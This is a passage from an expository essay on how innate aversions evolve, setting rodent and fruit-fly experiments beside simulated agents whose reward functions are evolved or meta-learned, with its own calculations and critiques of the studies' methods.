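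He applies the argument to medicine. Doctors can often block a cough or a fever safely because the body's response is stronger than the situation requires. Occasionally, though, blocking it causes serious harm, as when a patient develops pneumonia after doctors suppress their cough following surgery. Deleting an apparently useless aversion from an artificial agent carries the same kind of risk. If the danger it guards against occurs once in ten thousand lifetimes, a thousand lifetimes without the aversion would probably be uneventful.

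### Shadows overhead

A hawk hunting a mouse in the open has most of the features that favour an inborn aversion. It can kill the mouse at their first meeting, the mouse can see it coming, and a short run to cover takes little effort. Yilmaz and Meister tested whether mice respond to such a threat without having learned to in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013).

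The experiment used 40 laboratory mice, each in a box about half a metre square with a monitor above it and a covered nest in one corner. Each mouse had ten minutes to get used to the box. When it next crossed the middle, a black disc appeared overhead and grew in a quarter of a second from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle, about the width of a spread hand at arm's length. The display repeated this 15 times, with half-second pauses.

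Ten of the mice saw only this display. Most ran to the nest, and three started within a quarter of a second, before the disc had reached its full size. The others froze, often until the display ended. The mice responded the first time they saw the disc, so they cannot have learned the response from a bad experience with one.

Mice in other groups did not flee within a second from a white disc that grew or shrank, or from a disc that darkened without changing size. The black disc had no effect when it appeared below the floor. Mice fled within a second when the disc expanded at 35 degrees per second, but not when it expanded at a tenth or ten times that speed. Such a narrow trigger should limit false alarms from things like passing clouds, which darken the sky but do not approach the mouse quickly.

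The response appears in other laboratories, with some variation. All 58 male mice in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* were new to the display, and they either fled and then froze or froze at once. Yilmaz and Meister's mice at Harvard had always fled, but after the laboratory moved to Caltech, some of its mice froze. The researchers suspect the difference had to do with housing. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* reports that three species, the house mouse and two from North America, stopped moving in response to threats overhead.

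An innate response need not be present at birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, researchers tested 12 mice at 16 days of age, a few days after their eyes opened. Eleven did not run from the looming disc, although four froze. At that age the mice could barely walk normally, so a young mouse may depend on its nest for protection until the rest of the behaviour matures.

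Nobody has measured p, d, e and c for wild mice under hawks, so these experiments cannot check the value of s. They do show that mice inherit a response to a cue that comes before the harm. They also suggest that such a response can outlast the danger, since these mice came from a strain that people have bred indoors for many generations. (Some animals on islands without predators have lost their fears, which is the expected result when p falls to zero and c does not.)

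### One smell for many predators

A hawk's silhouette resembles that of most other birds of prey, so one aversion can protect against them all. When several dangers share a cue, their contributions add up:

s ≈ p₁d₁e₁ + p₂d₂e₂ + … − c

Suppose ten kinds of predator each kill one rat in a thousand. An aversion to just one of them, with the same e and c as before, would have an s of 0.0009 − 0.002, which is negative. An aversion to a smell all ten share would have an s of 0.009 − 0.002, or 0.007, the same as for the single common fox. Selection can therefore protect rats from a predator that is too rare to produce an aversion by itself, as long as it shares a smell with the others.

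Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, found a smell of this kind. A receptor in the mouse's nose responded to bobcat and mountain lion urine but not to urine from mice, rats or humans. They separated bobcat urine into its components and traced the response to a small molecule, 2-phenylethylamine. They then measured it in 123 urine samples from 38 species of mammal. Its concentration was highest in lions, at 340 micromoles per litre, and was above 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivores but in none of the 19 other species.

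To test behaviour, researchers put an odour in one corner of a square arena and recorded where 12 rats spent the next ten minutes. A rat with no preference would spend a quarter of its time in each quarter of the arena.

| Odour in the corner | Time in that quarter of the arena |
|---|---|
| Water | 26.7% |
| Benzylamine (a closely related molecule) | 29% |
| 2-phenylethylamine | 8.0% |
| Lion urine | 5.2% |
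| Coyote urine | 4.6% |

The molecule also raised the level of a stress hormone in the rats' blood to 194 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 103 with water. Mice avoided the molecule too. Ferrero and colleagues then used an enzyme to destroy the molecule in diluted lion urine. The rats no longer significantly avoided the urine, but they avoided it again when the researchers put the molecule back. This suggests that the enzyme had worked by destroying that molecule rather than something else in the urine.

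Laboratory rats have no experience of lions. Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a smell common to many carnivores lets rodents avoid dangerous species that neither they nor their ancestors have encountered. In *The olfactory hole-board test in rats*, rats also avoided holes containing urine from a puma or a mona monkey, which is an omnivore, but treated elk urine as neutral.

The ferret, which hunts rodents, was the only carnivore with less than 2 micromoles. Its single sample contained less of the molecule than hamster or mouse urine did, so a rat that relied on this cue alone might ignore a ferret. But rodents have other cues. *CD20/MS4A1 is a mammalian olfactory receptor* links a different kind of receptor in mice to unlearned avoidance of predators, and one of the compounds that activate this family of receptors is found in ferret urine. Other compounds, from wolf urine, cause fear in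 mice and deer, and *Pyrazine analogues from wolf urine induced unlearned fear in rats* reports the same effect in rats.

These animals may not all be recognising predators. TMT, a compound from fox droppings that researchers often use, frightens laboratory mice that have never met a fox. *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* reports that mice without a working receptor for pungent, irritating chemicals showed much less fear of TMT and a similar compound, although they could apparently still smell the second compound and learn to fear it. Some of what looks like an inherited fear of foxes may therefore be an aversion to irritation in the nose, which is much more general and could have spread for reasons unrelated to foxes.

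Species also differ in their responses. In *Fear effects on bank voles*, 2-phenylethylamine, which many carnivores produce, was the best repellent of the compounds tested, but TMT, which is associated with foxes, attracted the voles. The evidence for a general cue is thus stronger for 2-phenylethylamine than for TMT.

### Inheriting a readiness to learn

Poison is harder for selection to detect, because a poisonous plant in one valley may taste like an edible plant in the next. In every valley, though, illness usually comes from something the animal ate. A rat could inherit a tendency to link illness to food and learn from experience which tastes to avoid, provided that its first dose did not kill it.

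John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in 1966 in the bright-noisy-water experiment. Their rats drank sweet water while a light and a noise came on. Some rats then received an electric shock, and others became ill after exposure to X-rays. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats afterwards avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse. Both groups had encountered the same cues, so one cue being easier to notice cannot alone explain the results.

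Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and found the same split, with shock making rats avoid a size and illness making them avoid a taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later history by a researcher in the field, notes that the original study lacked important controls, which subsequent research added. For example, illness alone might make a rat wary of any strong taste, even one it had never connected with being ill.

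Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness begins four to six hours later, and psychologists have not found learning over such long delays in other situations. This ability helps rats avoid slow poisons. If a rat looked for the cause of its illness only in the last few seconds, it would blame whatever it was doing when it fell ill.

Psychologists call this prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats it as an adjustment of ordinary learning to particular kinds of information. In the Q-learning rule, this would mean replacing the single learning rate α with several inherited ones. With a rate of 0.9 for taste and illness, one bad meal would almost completely determine the rat's estimate of that food, while a rate of 0.01 for noise and illness would leave its estimate of a noise almost unchanged. The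 rat inherits no aversion to any particular food, but it can acquire one after very few bad meals.

The rat experiments show what rats learn easily, but not how they came to learn that way. Fruit flies breed fast enough for researchers to watch learning evolve. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, gave flies a choice of surfaces to lay their eggs on, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance. The researchers then removed the quinine, and flies that remembered it and still avoided that surface several hours later contributed more to the next generation. The experiment used eight selected populations and eight controls, each with 150 flies. By about generation 15 of 51, the selected flies had become clearly better at avoiding the surface that had contained quinine.

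With only 150 flies in a population, drift would outweigh any advantage much below 1/150, or about 0.7 per cent. The experiment could succeed because the researchers made the reward for learning large and repeated the test in every generation. A danger that affected one fly in ten thousand would have had no detectable effect on evolution in populations of that size.

Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, showed that selection can determine which associations flies learn most easily. Flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and smell. In some populations, the smell paired with quinine was the more reliable guide to which site to avoid, and in others the colour paired with quinine was. After 40 generations, flies from the smell-reliable populations learned about smells better than colours, and flies from the colour-reliable populations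 did the reverse.

Reliability also helps explain when an animal should inherit an aversion rather than learn it. Let f be how often the same option is the bad one from generation to generation, and q how often an individual's early experience correctly identifies the bad option for the rest of its life. An inherited aversion is right with frequency f, and a learned one with frequency q. The numbers below are invented, and they ignore every disadvantage of learning except wrong answers.

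| The fly's world | f | q | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange sites are nearly always bitter | 95% | 80% | A fixed aversion to orange |
| The bitter site changes between generations but seldom within a life | 50% | 90% | A readiness to learn |
| The bitter site changes from hour to hour | 50% | 50% | Neither |

Dunlap and Stephens's flies come closest to the second row for the reliable cue and to the third for the unreliable one. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report in a review, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, that theorists agree the evolution of learning depends on how predictable environmental change is and how fast it happens. They add that this is difficult to test directly, because comparisons between living species rest on guesses about the past. Dunlap's laboratory has used flies to study innate preferences as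 well as learning, but it lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, as it reports on the *experimental evolution of cognition* page of Cognition on the Wing.

Quinine tastes bad but does a fly little harm, so all the flies could survive learning to avoid it. If learning kills with probability d, only a fraction (1 − d) × q of learners end up both alive and right. In the second row, learning that killed half the flies would reduce this from 90 to 45 per cent, which is worse than a fixed aversion chosen by tossing a coin, though that gives little protection either. When a danger is deadly and takes a different form in every generation, as with a lethal mushroom whose appearance keeps changing, animals cannot survive learning to avoid it, and selection has no consistent cue on which to build an aversion unless the forms have something else in common.

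### A danger with no history

If no lineage has ever met a danger, p has always been zero for it, and so has pde. Animals can then have an innate aversion to the danger only if it happens to resemble an older one. Mice did not evolve with computer monitors, but the disc that Yilmaz and Meister showed on a monitor overhead grew as a diving hawk would.

When false alarms do little harm, evolved aversions can also protect an animal from dangers its ancestors never saw. An animal that runs at a one per cent chance of danger will also run from many new things, most of them harmless but occasionally one that is dangerous. The range of things it can flee without doing itself more harm than good depends on c, since a rat that fled from every unfamiliar smell would starve.

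The resemblance also has to be in something the animal can sense, which may be unrelated to what makes the new thing dangerous. A rat may refuse the farmer's bait if it is bitter, but it will eat bait that tastes of grain. If the dose only makes it ill for a day, it will probably avoid that taste in future, because rats readily connect tastes with illness.

An animal that survives a new danger can still learn the wrong lesson from it. Garcia and Koelling's rats fell ill from a dose of X-rays that no wild rat had ever encountered. They responded as if they had eaten something bad and avoided sweet water, though the water had not harmed them and avoiding it would not have protected them from the next exposure.

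## Does fear evolve when reward functions compete in a simulated ecosystem?

The fox calculation treated foxes as a fixed hazard. Real foxes breed when rats are easy to catch and starve when they are not, so one rat's risk depends partly on how well other rats avoid foxes. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, built a world in which simulated animals inherit reward functions, learn from them, and breed or die according to how well they feed. In a follow-up study, they added predators that also evolve. Most of the prey evolved a dislike for the sight of predators, but in two of the five runs, more prey liked it than disliked it. When pitfalls replaced predators, every surviving population evolved a liking for pitfalls.

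### Selection without a score

Like Ackley and Littman, some later experimenters let agents evolve without computing a score for them. Elfwing (2007) did this in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* with Cyber Rodents, robots from a project on the origins of reward and emotion.

A laboratory has too few robots to form an evolving population, so each Cyber Rodent hosted a small population of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. To reproduce, an agent had to exchange its inherited settings with an agent that was controlling another robot. Its chance of producing offspring depended on its "health" at that moment, so letting the battery run low reduced that chance, even though the program did not rank agents against each other.

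In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolve three things in one framework: how the robot chooses a basic behaviour based on its surroundings and energy level, learning parameters such as those that control exploration, and extra rewards that supplement the main one. Elfwing reports that solutions evolved in simulation also transferred to the physical robots.

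In a related study, *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved potential-based shaping rewards to improve early performance and reach a reliable policy sooner. Such shaping could speed up the robot's learning but could not give it a lasting aversion.

Kanagawa and Doya took up this line of work but let the whole reward function evolve.

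### A world with food and no enemies

Their first world is a flat, walled area where round agents push themselves about and eat by touching food. An agent's reward at each step is

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Each newborn inherits the two weights from its single parent, with small random changes and an occasional large one. Its policy network starts out random, so it inherits no behaviour. Agents use energy to stay alive and to move, and must eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps to keep their energy up. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. They can also die of old age.

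The first agents had weights close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive in almost every agent in all five runs, and usually above 4 out of a maximum of 10. This preference for food evolved without being built in, because agents that had it ate more and left more offspring.

The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as the researchers had expected, since a mild dislike of effort saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive. The researchers suspect that a liking for movement helps newborns by giving them something to learn from before they find their first meal, though it may later make an experienced forager waste energy. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

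Selection had little effect when food was easy to find, because an agent that bumps into enough food by accident gains little from wanting it. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and the weight for food rose only a little. When food was concentrated in the middle of the map, almost nothing evolved.

The version with poison is the most relevant to innate aversions. Agents could tell poisonous items from normal food by sight, and a separate weight determined how much they liked eating the poisonous ones. A normal item supplied 1 unit of energy and a poisonous one took some away (the paper gives the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another). In most runs the weight for poison became positive, although one would expect it to be negative.

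The poison was probably too mild. The world had room for 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, and an agent that ate both in those proportions would still gain at least 0.6 units per item on average. Poison-eaters could therefore survive and breed. Avoiding poison brought only a modest advantage, perhaps too small to outweigh chance in populations of around 140. Kanagawa and Doya also tried a food that supplied only 0.2 units. Its reward weight ranged from negative to positive across agents, even though eating it was beneficial. They conclude that selection keeps the most important reward stable while the less important ones vary.

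The researchers' mutation rule makes the weights likely to drift. When they applied it without selection, the weights first stayed near zero and then spread into all four corners of the permitted range. A large weight in a single run is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it. Agreement between runs is better evidence, because independent runs are unlikely to drift the same way by chance, just as five coin tosses have only a 1 in 32 chance of all coming up heads.

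### Adding predators

For the follow-up, Kanagawa and Doya built a larger square world with two species: prey, which eat food, and predators, which eat prey. Both species inherit four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. A negative weight for seeing predators makes the sight of one unpleasant, which the researchers call fear. A positive weight for seeing prey makes the sight of other prey pleasant to prey.

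An animal sees up to 120 units ahead, six times the width of a prey animal, within a 120-degree arc. Prey can therefore receive the penalty before the predator reaches them, when they can still escape and learn from it. The penalty also seems to stop as soon as the predator is out of view, so a frightened animal could end it just by turning its back, although turning is also the first step in running away.

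From birth, the sensors distinguish predators from prey, so evolution only had to determine whether seeing a predator counts as good or bad, and how strongly. A real rat's ancestors also had to evolve the ability to recognize predators.

As before, newborns have random networks. They learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The animal acts for 1,024 steps and records what happened. PPO then estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, makes those more likely, and makes the others less likely. It also limits how much the policy changes in each round of learning. With the setting used here, raising an action's probability from 10 per cent to more than 12 per cent in one round has no further benefit, so a strong habit takes several good rounds to form.

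So a newborn prey animal with a strong inherited fear still moves at random for up to 1,024 steps. Its fear can train it to flee only if it survives long enough to learn.

Energy again determines births and deaths. Prey become much more likely to reproduce once they have about 30 units of energy, while predators need 260 or more and use energy about ten times as fast. Each of the five runs lasted 10.24 million steps, or between 473 and 501 generations of prey. Each generation therefore lasted about 21,000 steps, or roughly twenty rounds of learning.

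### Fear, company and a liking for predators

Fear evolved in most of the prey, but how common it was varied considerably between runs. Fearful prey were dominant in runs 3 and 5. In runs 2 and 4, prey with a positive weight for seeing predators were more common, and they also liked each other's company. Both kinds of prey were present in all five runs.

Prey that evolved a liking for predators may have survived because the predators in those cases had only a weak reward for seeing prey, so approaching them carried little risk. Because the two species evolved together, the results do not show whether the predators' weak reward allowed the prey to become bold or arose for some other reason.

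Staying near other prey may also have protected the animals. If a predator can eat only one animal at a time, each member of a group is less likely to be the victim. In one population, one lineage had a strong taste for company and little fear of predators, while another had more fear. The two coexisted for a time before the more fearful lineage replaced the sociable one.

Averages can mislead here, because an average weight near zero might describe either a population that is indifferent to predators or one made up of two groups with opposite tastes. Fear is also only one of several traits that can evolve in response to predators. A biologist who found no fear in the sociable lineage might conclude that predators had never mattered to it, when they may be the reason it evolved a taste for company.

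The most direct evidence of selection comes from a run in which the predators had large mouths and strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey. They ate so many prey that the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out after about two million steps. Around the time of the collapse, the prey's average reward weight for seeing predators fell sharply, probably because the predators had eaten many of the prey that found seeing them rewarding.

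### Better hunters and richer worlds

Predators with larger mouths catch prey more easily. As mouth size increased, the number of prey fell, and the remaining prey evolved stronger fear, a stronger preference for company, and a smaller reward weight for eating. This is the clearest effect in the study, and it is what one would expect if deadlier predators make avoidance more valuable.

Predators with small mouths evolved a strongly positive reward weight for eating, while those with large mouths often evolved a negative one. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint may keep large-mouthed predators from destroying their food supply.

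That would benefit the whole population, but a greedy predator gets its extra meals at once and shares the later shortage with all the others, so individual selection should usually favour greed. Two other explanations seem at least as likely. A predator with a huge mouth may catch enough prey without a strong drive to eat, so its weight for eating can drift, as the weight for food did when food was plentiful. The comparison also uses animals born after nine million steps, which leaves out runs where greedy predators wiped themselves out at two million steps and makes predators look more restrained than they tend to be.

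The researchers then changed how fast food grew back.

| World | Runs reported | Prey's response to seeing the danger | Prey's response to seeing each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predators and food | 5 | Fear in most prey, liking more common in two runs | Varied, with a taste for company in those two runs |
| Predators with larger mouths | 5 | Stronger fear | Stronger taste for company |
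| Slower food growth | 5 of 6 | About the same as standard | More prey avoided company |
| Faster food growth | 5 of 13 | Liking in most prey | Not clearly reported as a trend |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 5 of 7 | Liking in all five runs | Dislike of company in all five runs |

Slower growth made prey more solitary, presumably because they had to compete for each item, but their fear changed little. The number of predators also fell from about 23 to 18, which the researchers think reduced the pressure to maintain fear.

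The result in the rich world is harder to explain. The extra food ended up feeding the predators, so there were more predators and fewer prey. If more predators led to more fear, fear should have increased, but most of the prey had a positive weight for seeing predators. The explanation for the poor world, that prey need less fear when there are fewer predators, therefore doesn't work here.

One possible reason is that Kanagawa and Doya had to leave out 8 of the 13 runs in the rich world because of extinctions, compared with 1 of 6 in the poor world. The five remaining runs would show less fear than is typical if fearful prey were so hard to catch that their predators starved, and more if bold prey died out. The weights in all 13 populations just before any extinction would help to show whether the exclusions biased the result, but for now the finding for rich worlds is weak.

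### Why the prey came to like pitfalls

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls and the weight for predators with a weight for pitfalls. Falling into a pitfall took away 10 units of energy. The population died out in two of seven runs, and the weight for pitfalls became positive in the other five.

If its sign were random, all five runs would agree, in either direction, about once in 16 tries, so the agreement is suggestive but does not rule out luck. A map of deaths from one run gives some independent support, because many agents died close to pitfalls, as we would expect if something drew them there.

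Food probably drew the agents to the pitfalls, since many items lay clustered around them. Food grows back after agents eat it, and they presumably eat it fastest where that is safe, which leaves a surplus near the pitfalls for agents that like them. The better grain under the hedge tempted the rat in the same way, but a pitfall often did not kill, and some agents survived falling in three or four times.

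The sight of a pitfall therefore signaled both a possible loss of 10 units and food nearby, and a single weight had to cover both. An agent could not inherit a liking for the food around a pitfall together with a dislike of its edge, although it could learn during its life to take the food without falling in. Fear of pitfalls would have made agents miss many meals while preventing few deaths.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting played an important part in the evolution of fear. Predators are the only things in these worlds that pursue prey. But unlike the predators, the pitfalls were also usually not lethal, could not multiply, and collected food around them. Any of these differences alone might explain why fear failed to evolve, so the experiment cannot show that movement matters.

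Changing one feature at a time would separate the effects of deadliness, movement and nearby food. The researchers could make the pitfalls deadly but leave them in place, let them wander without making them deadlier, or keep food from gathering near them. If fear of deadly, stationary pitfalls evolved, hunting would not be necessary for fear to evolve. Such runs should be feasible, since the earlier, smaller simulation took only 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

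### Rewards that resemble emotions

Fear of predators is a response to one kind of thing, but a search can also find rewards that depend on the agent's overall situation. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions arise from evaluations of this sort, such as how new or how pleasant a situation is. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built reward features by hand from four such dimensions and used them to guide a learning agent. Later, in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2016), they let an evolutionary search choose the features and then checked whether the results resembled emotions.

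The search used genetic programming, which recombines and randomly changes a population of formulas. Each formula was a reward function built from quantities that a learning agent can track, such as how often it has visited a state, how valuable an action seems, and how far away a goal appears to be. The agents hunted prey in several grid worlds where they could not sense everything they needed, and fitness was the number of prey they caught.

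Five signals emerged from the most successful formulas:

- fitness, the agent's estimate of the immediate external reward for an action
- value, its estimate of the long-term reward for that action
- advantage, how good the action is compared with the best one available
- predictability, how likely the action is to lead to a particular state
- novelty, a negative measure of how new a state is to the agent

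The researchers then tested different weightings of the five signals in new, larger and more complicated worlds based on the video game Pac-Man. The best combinations guided the agents better than the external reward alone. Predictability resembles the prediction errors in Sorg's reward functions, but Sorg chose to include those himself, whereas predictability emerged here from a wider range of options.

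Sequeira and colleagues argue that the signals correspond to dimensions in appraisal theory. The signals do resemble those dimensions, but only loosely. Dimensions such as novelty and pleasantness are broad, and the ingredients included visit counts and estimated values, so a useful formula had a good chance of resembling one of the dimensions. None of the five signals concerns other animals, although appraisal theory has a social dimension.

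Like Sorg's aversion to surprise, most of these signals depend on experience, so they give a newborn little protection from a danger that no ancestor met. Novelty is available from the first step, but whether it protects a newborn depends on the sign of its weight. A reward function that helps an agent find prey may well make new places attractive.

### Other ways for rewards to compete

The later paper *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* also places reinforcement learners in a simulated world with a simplified form of evolution. It stresses that these learners live on a single timeline and cannot replay a past choice to improve on it, which makes a fatal mistake final.

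*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents directly for the success of their genes instead of searching for a reward function. In one version, an agent receives 1 for every birth in the population and loses 1 for every death, each multiplied by the similarity between the other agent's genes and its own, so the fitness-based reward extends to relatives.

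An agent loses reward when a relative dies, so the survivors could learn about deadly dangers if they connect the penalty with whatever killed the relative. A rat might make that connection if it saw a fox kill the relative, but not if it was asleep in the burrow.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) let reward functions compete without any births or deaths among the agents. Language models write the reward functions as short programs. Each program trains its own policy, and the system then scores every policy under every program in the population. A program survives if its own policy scores at least as well on it as every other policy and better than random behaviour. One language model looks at the results and suggests what kind of reward to try next, and another writes the code.

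The researchers tested this in a card-handling world and three simulated control tasks, including a hopping robot. The final populations were 1.8 times as diverse in behaviour as those from a version without the planning model. On ten card tasks that played no part in the evolution, an agent trained for 10,000 episodes to switch between the evolved policies did better overall than policies trained from scratch for 20,000.

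Programs in Habitats survive by a different rule from Kanagawa and Doya's prey. A program stays in the population if an agent can learn to do what it rewards and no other policy does it better. This rule doesn't favour rewards that keep an agent alive. If the world contained a pit, a program that rewarded jumping into it could survive as easily as one that rewarded staying away, as long as its own policy was the best at jumping in.

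## Can gradients or program search find rewards that warn of danger?

Singh and colleagues could test every candidate in their thirst experiment because each reward function had only four numbers, and 3,240 combinations covered the range coarsely. Eight numbers at the same coarseness would require about ten million combinations, and a neural network that computes a reward can have thousands of numbers or more. Researchers therefore use faster methods, such as evolving rewards as small computer programs, calculating how a change to the reward would affect an agent's later life, or having a language model write the reward.

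Gradient methods and program search can quickly find an aversion to a harm that simulated agents often meet and survive. Aversions to rare or fatal harms are harder to find, because most of these searches get information about danger only from what happens in the simulated lives.

### Rewards as evolved programs

Genetic programming, which produced Sequeira and colleagues' emotion-like signals, can search for a reward without a list of candidates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) tried it on the Hungry-Thirsty experiment. Each program received some of what the agent could sense and returned a reward, and the search scored the program by how much its agents ate across a range of environments.

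The best evolved program that took only hunger and thirst as inputs beat the best of Singh and colleagues' candidates. Niekum attributes this to the finer values that evolution could use. He then let the reward depend on the agent's position too. This greatly enlarged the space of possible programs, and the search lagged behind the simpler version for about ten generations but ended with a slightly better reward.

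He also tried adding two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and progress slowed relatively little. This is encouraging for warning cues, because a rat's reward function has to respond to the smell of fox and ignore many irrelevant smells. But thirst interferes with eating repeatedly in a single simulated life, so every test contains plenty of evidence about it. If a danger appeared in only one test in a hundred, a program that reacted to one of the random numbers could easily outscore one that reacted to the real cue.

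Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that a search for rewards might be particularly useful when environments differ from life to life, when they change during a life, and when lives are short. Animals in a dangerous world also have short lives, but a good reward might extend them by helping the animals avoid danger, whereas no reward can extend a lifetime that an experimenter has set to end early.

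### Following a reward through one lesson

Program search shows only that one reward scored higher than another. A meta-gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number in the reward function, and how much a small change would affect the agent's fitness. Calculating it requires tracing how each number affects the agent's learning, how that learning changes its behaviour, and how the behaviour changes its fitness.

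Let η be a number in the reward function, θ a number in the agent's policy and α the learning rate. After one experience, the new policy is

θ′ = θ + α × g(θ, η)

where g is the change that the learning rule makes in response to the reward. If F(θ′) is the fitness that the agent earns afterwards, the chain rule gives

dF/dη = (dF/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη) = (dF/dθ′) × α × (∂g/∂η)

The first factor is the effect of behaviour on fitness, and the rest is the effect of the reward on behaviour. The outer search moves η a small step in whichever direction raises F, then repeats the calculation.

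Suppose θ is the rat's inclination to feed at the hedge, η is its reward for smelling fox there, and α is 0.1. The rat is at first equally likely to go to the hedge or to the open soil. Under policy gradient, a common learning rule, one visit to the hedge changes θ by 0.1 × 0.5 for each unit of η, so dθ′/dη is 0.05. A small rise in θ then raises the chance of going to the hedge by a quarter as much, so dF/dθ′ is a quarter of the difference in fitness between the two places.

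As before, a meal is worth 1 in the open and 2 at the hedge, where the fox kills the rat on one visit in five. Suppose also that a dead rat loses 20 units of future food.

| What the search observes at the hedge | Hedge compared with open soil | dF/dη | Effect on the smell of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fox (four visits in five) | 1 better | +0.0125 | Slightly more pleasant |
| Fox (one visit in five) | 21 worse | −0.2625 | Much less pleasant |
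| Average over many visits | 3.4 worse | −0.0425 | Less pleasant |

The average gradient has the right sign, so a search that samples enough visits will make the smell unpleasant. But updating η from a sample with no fox is worse than leaving it alone, because that sample's gradient points towards the danger. And if the rat has not yet been near the hedge, η has not affected its learning, so dθ′/dη is zero and the calculation gives no guidance.

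In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) carried this calculation backwards through the whole life of a learner similar to Q-learning. In Hungry-Thirsty, they started from random negative rewards and, after somewhat more than 100 simulated lives, had a reward function nearly as good as the best from the exhaustive search. The computation took minutes. In Boxes, they found a reward function within 30 lives that had slightly higher total fitness than the exhaustive search's best, 13,833 against 13,374.

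The Boxes reward got its high total by helping agents learn very fast in some environments, though they failed to learn in others. Dabney and Barto explain that their objective was total fitness, so the quick gains in some environments outweighed the losses elsewhere. They also found that the gradients tended to grow out of control or shrink to nothing as they passed back through the steps of an agent's life.

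A life with zero fitness gives no gradient, so Dabney and Barto instead took a partly random step that mostly lowered the reward for whatever the agent had done most often. This makes sense for an agent that starved while wandering in circles. It would do little for a rat that fed safely in the open for weeks, then died on its first visit to the hedge without leaving offspring, because the fatal step happened only once and its reward would hardly change.

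### An object that is never worth collecting

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, applied meta-gradients to rewards produced by a neural network with a memory. The network receives the agent's whole history, so it can reward the same object differently early and late in life. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from this inner reward. The search maximises the lifetime return, which is the total reward from the task itself over many episodes and takes the place of fitness in the optimal reward problem. For each action, the gradient has three factors:

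∇η J = E [ G × ∇θ log π(a | s) × ∇η θ ]

Here J is the expected lifetime return, and G is the return from this action onwards. The middle factor is the change in the policy that would make the action more likely, and the last factor is how the inner reward has affected the policy so far. If a high return follows an action, the search strengthens the rewards that made that action more likely.

In the Random ABC task, an agent has up to ten steps to reach one of three objects in a small room, and reaching any of them ends the episode. Each object's value is fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes but differs from one lifetime to the next. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. So B is never worth collecting, while A is worth trying because it may be the best of the three.

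The learned reward steered new agents away from B. Moving towards B brought a negative inner reward throughout training, even if the agent had never tried B. In the illustrated lifetime, the reward encouraged the agent to visit A first, then C, and then to keep returning to whichever was better. Agents trained on this reward performed nearly as well as a handwritten strategy that assumes from the start that B is bad.

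This is an innate aversion, and a gradient found it although nobody specified which object to avoid. But B never did more than half a point of damage. Touching it ended an episode but not the agent's life, so the search had a steady supply of agents that had touched B. Like Kanagawa and Doya's newborn prey, a new agent moves at random at first, so it may still walk into B.

If an object could kill, the choice of objective would matter as well. Suppose A ended the agent's life whenever its value was negative. An agent that always collected C would average 12.5 points over 50 episodes, if later points count as much as early ones. An agent could do better by trying C first and then trying A only if C was worth less than about 0.26. It would average about 15.6 points, although A would kill about a quarter of such agents. A search for the highest average return would therefore favour a reward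 that causes many newborn agents to die, even if the search had perfect information about A.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version in which A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the inner reward for the agent's established habit turned negative. This made the agent's behaviour less fixed, and the agent adapted faster to the swap. Like the winters in Robinson and Bullinaria's simulation, the swaps came on the same schedule in every life, so the search could prepare agents for a change they had not yet experienced.

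In another task, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's own reward never opened one, but new agents trained on the learned reward learned to fetch the key. A search can evidently attach value to something that only leads to a later benefit. An aversion to a warning cue has the same structure, except that the cue precedes harm, but none of the boxes in this task was fatal.

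### Reusing the reward in a different body

The reward also worked for agents unlike those used in the search. Zheng and colleagues reversed the direction in which each action moved the agent, and in another test they added four diagonal moves. New agents could still learn from the reward in both cases, because it depended on what happened in the room rather than on which action the agent had chosen. The reward also helped Q-learning agents, although the search had used a different learning method.

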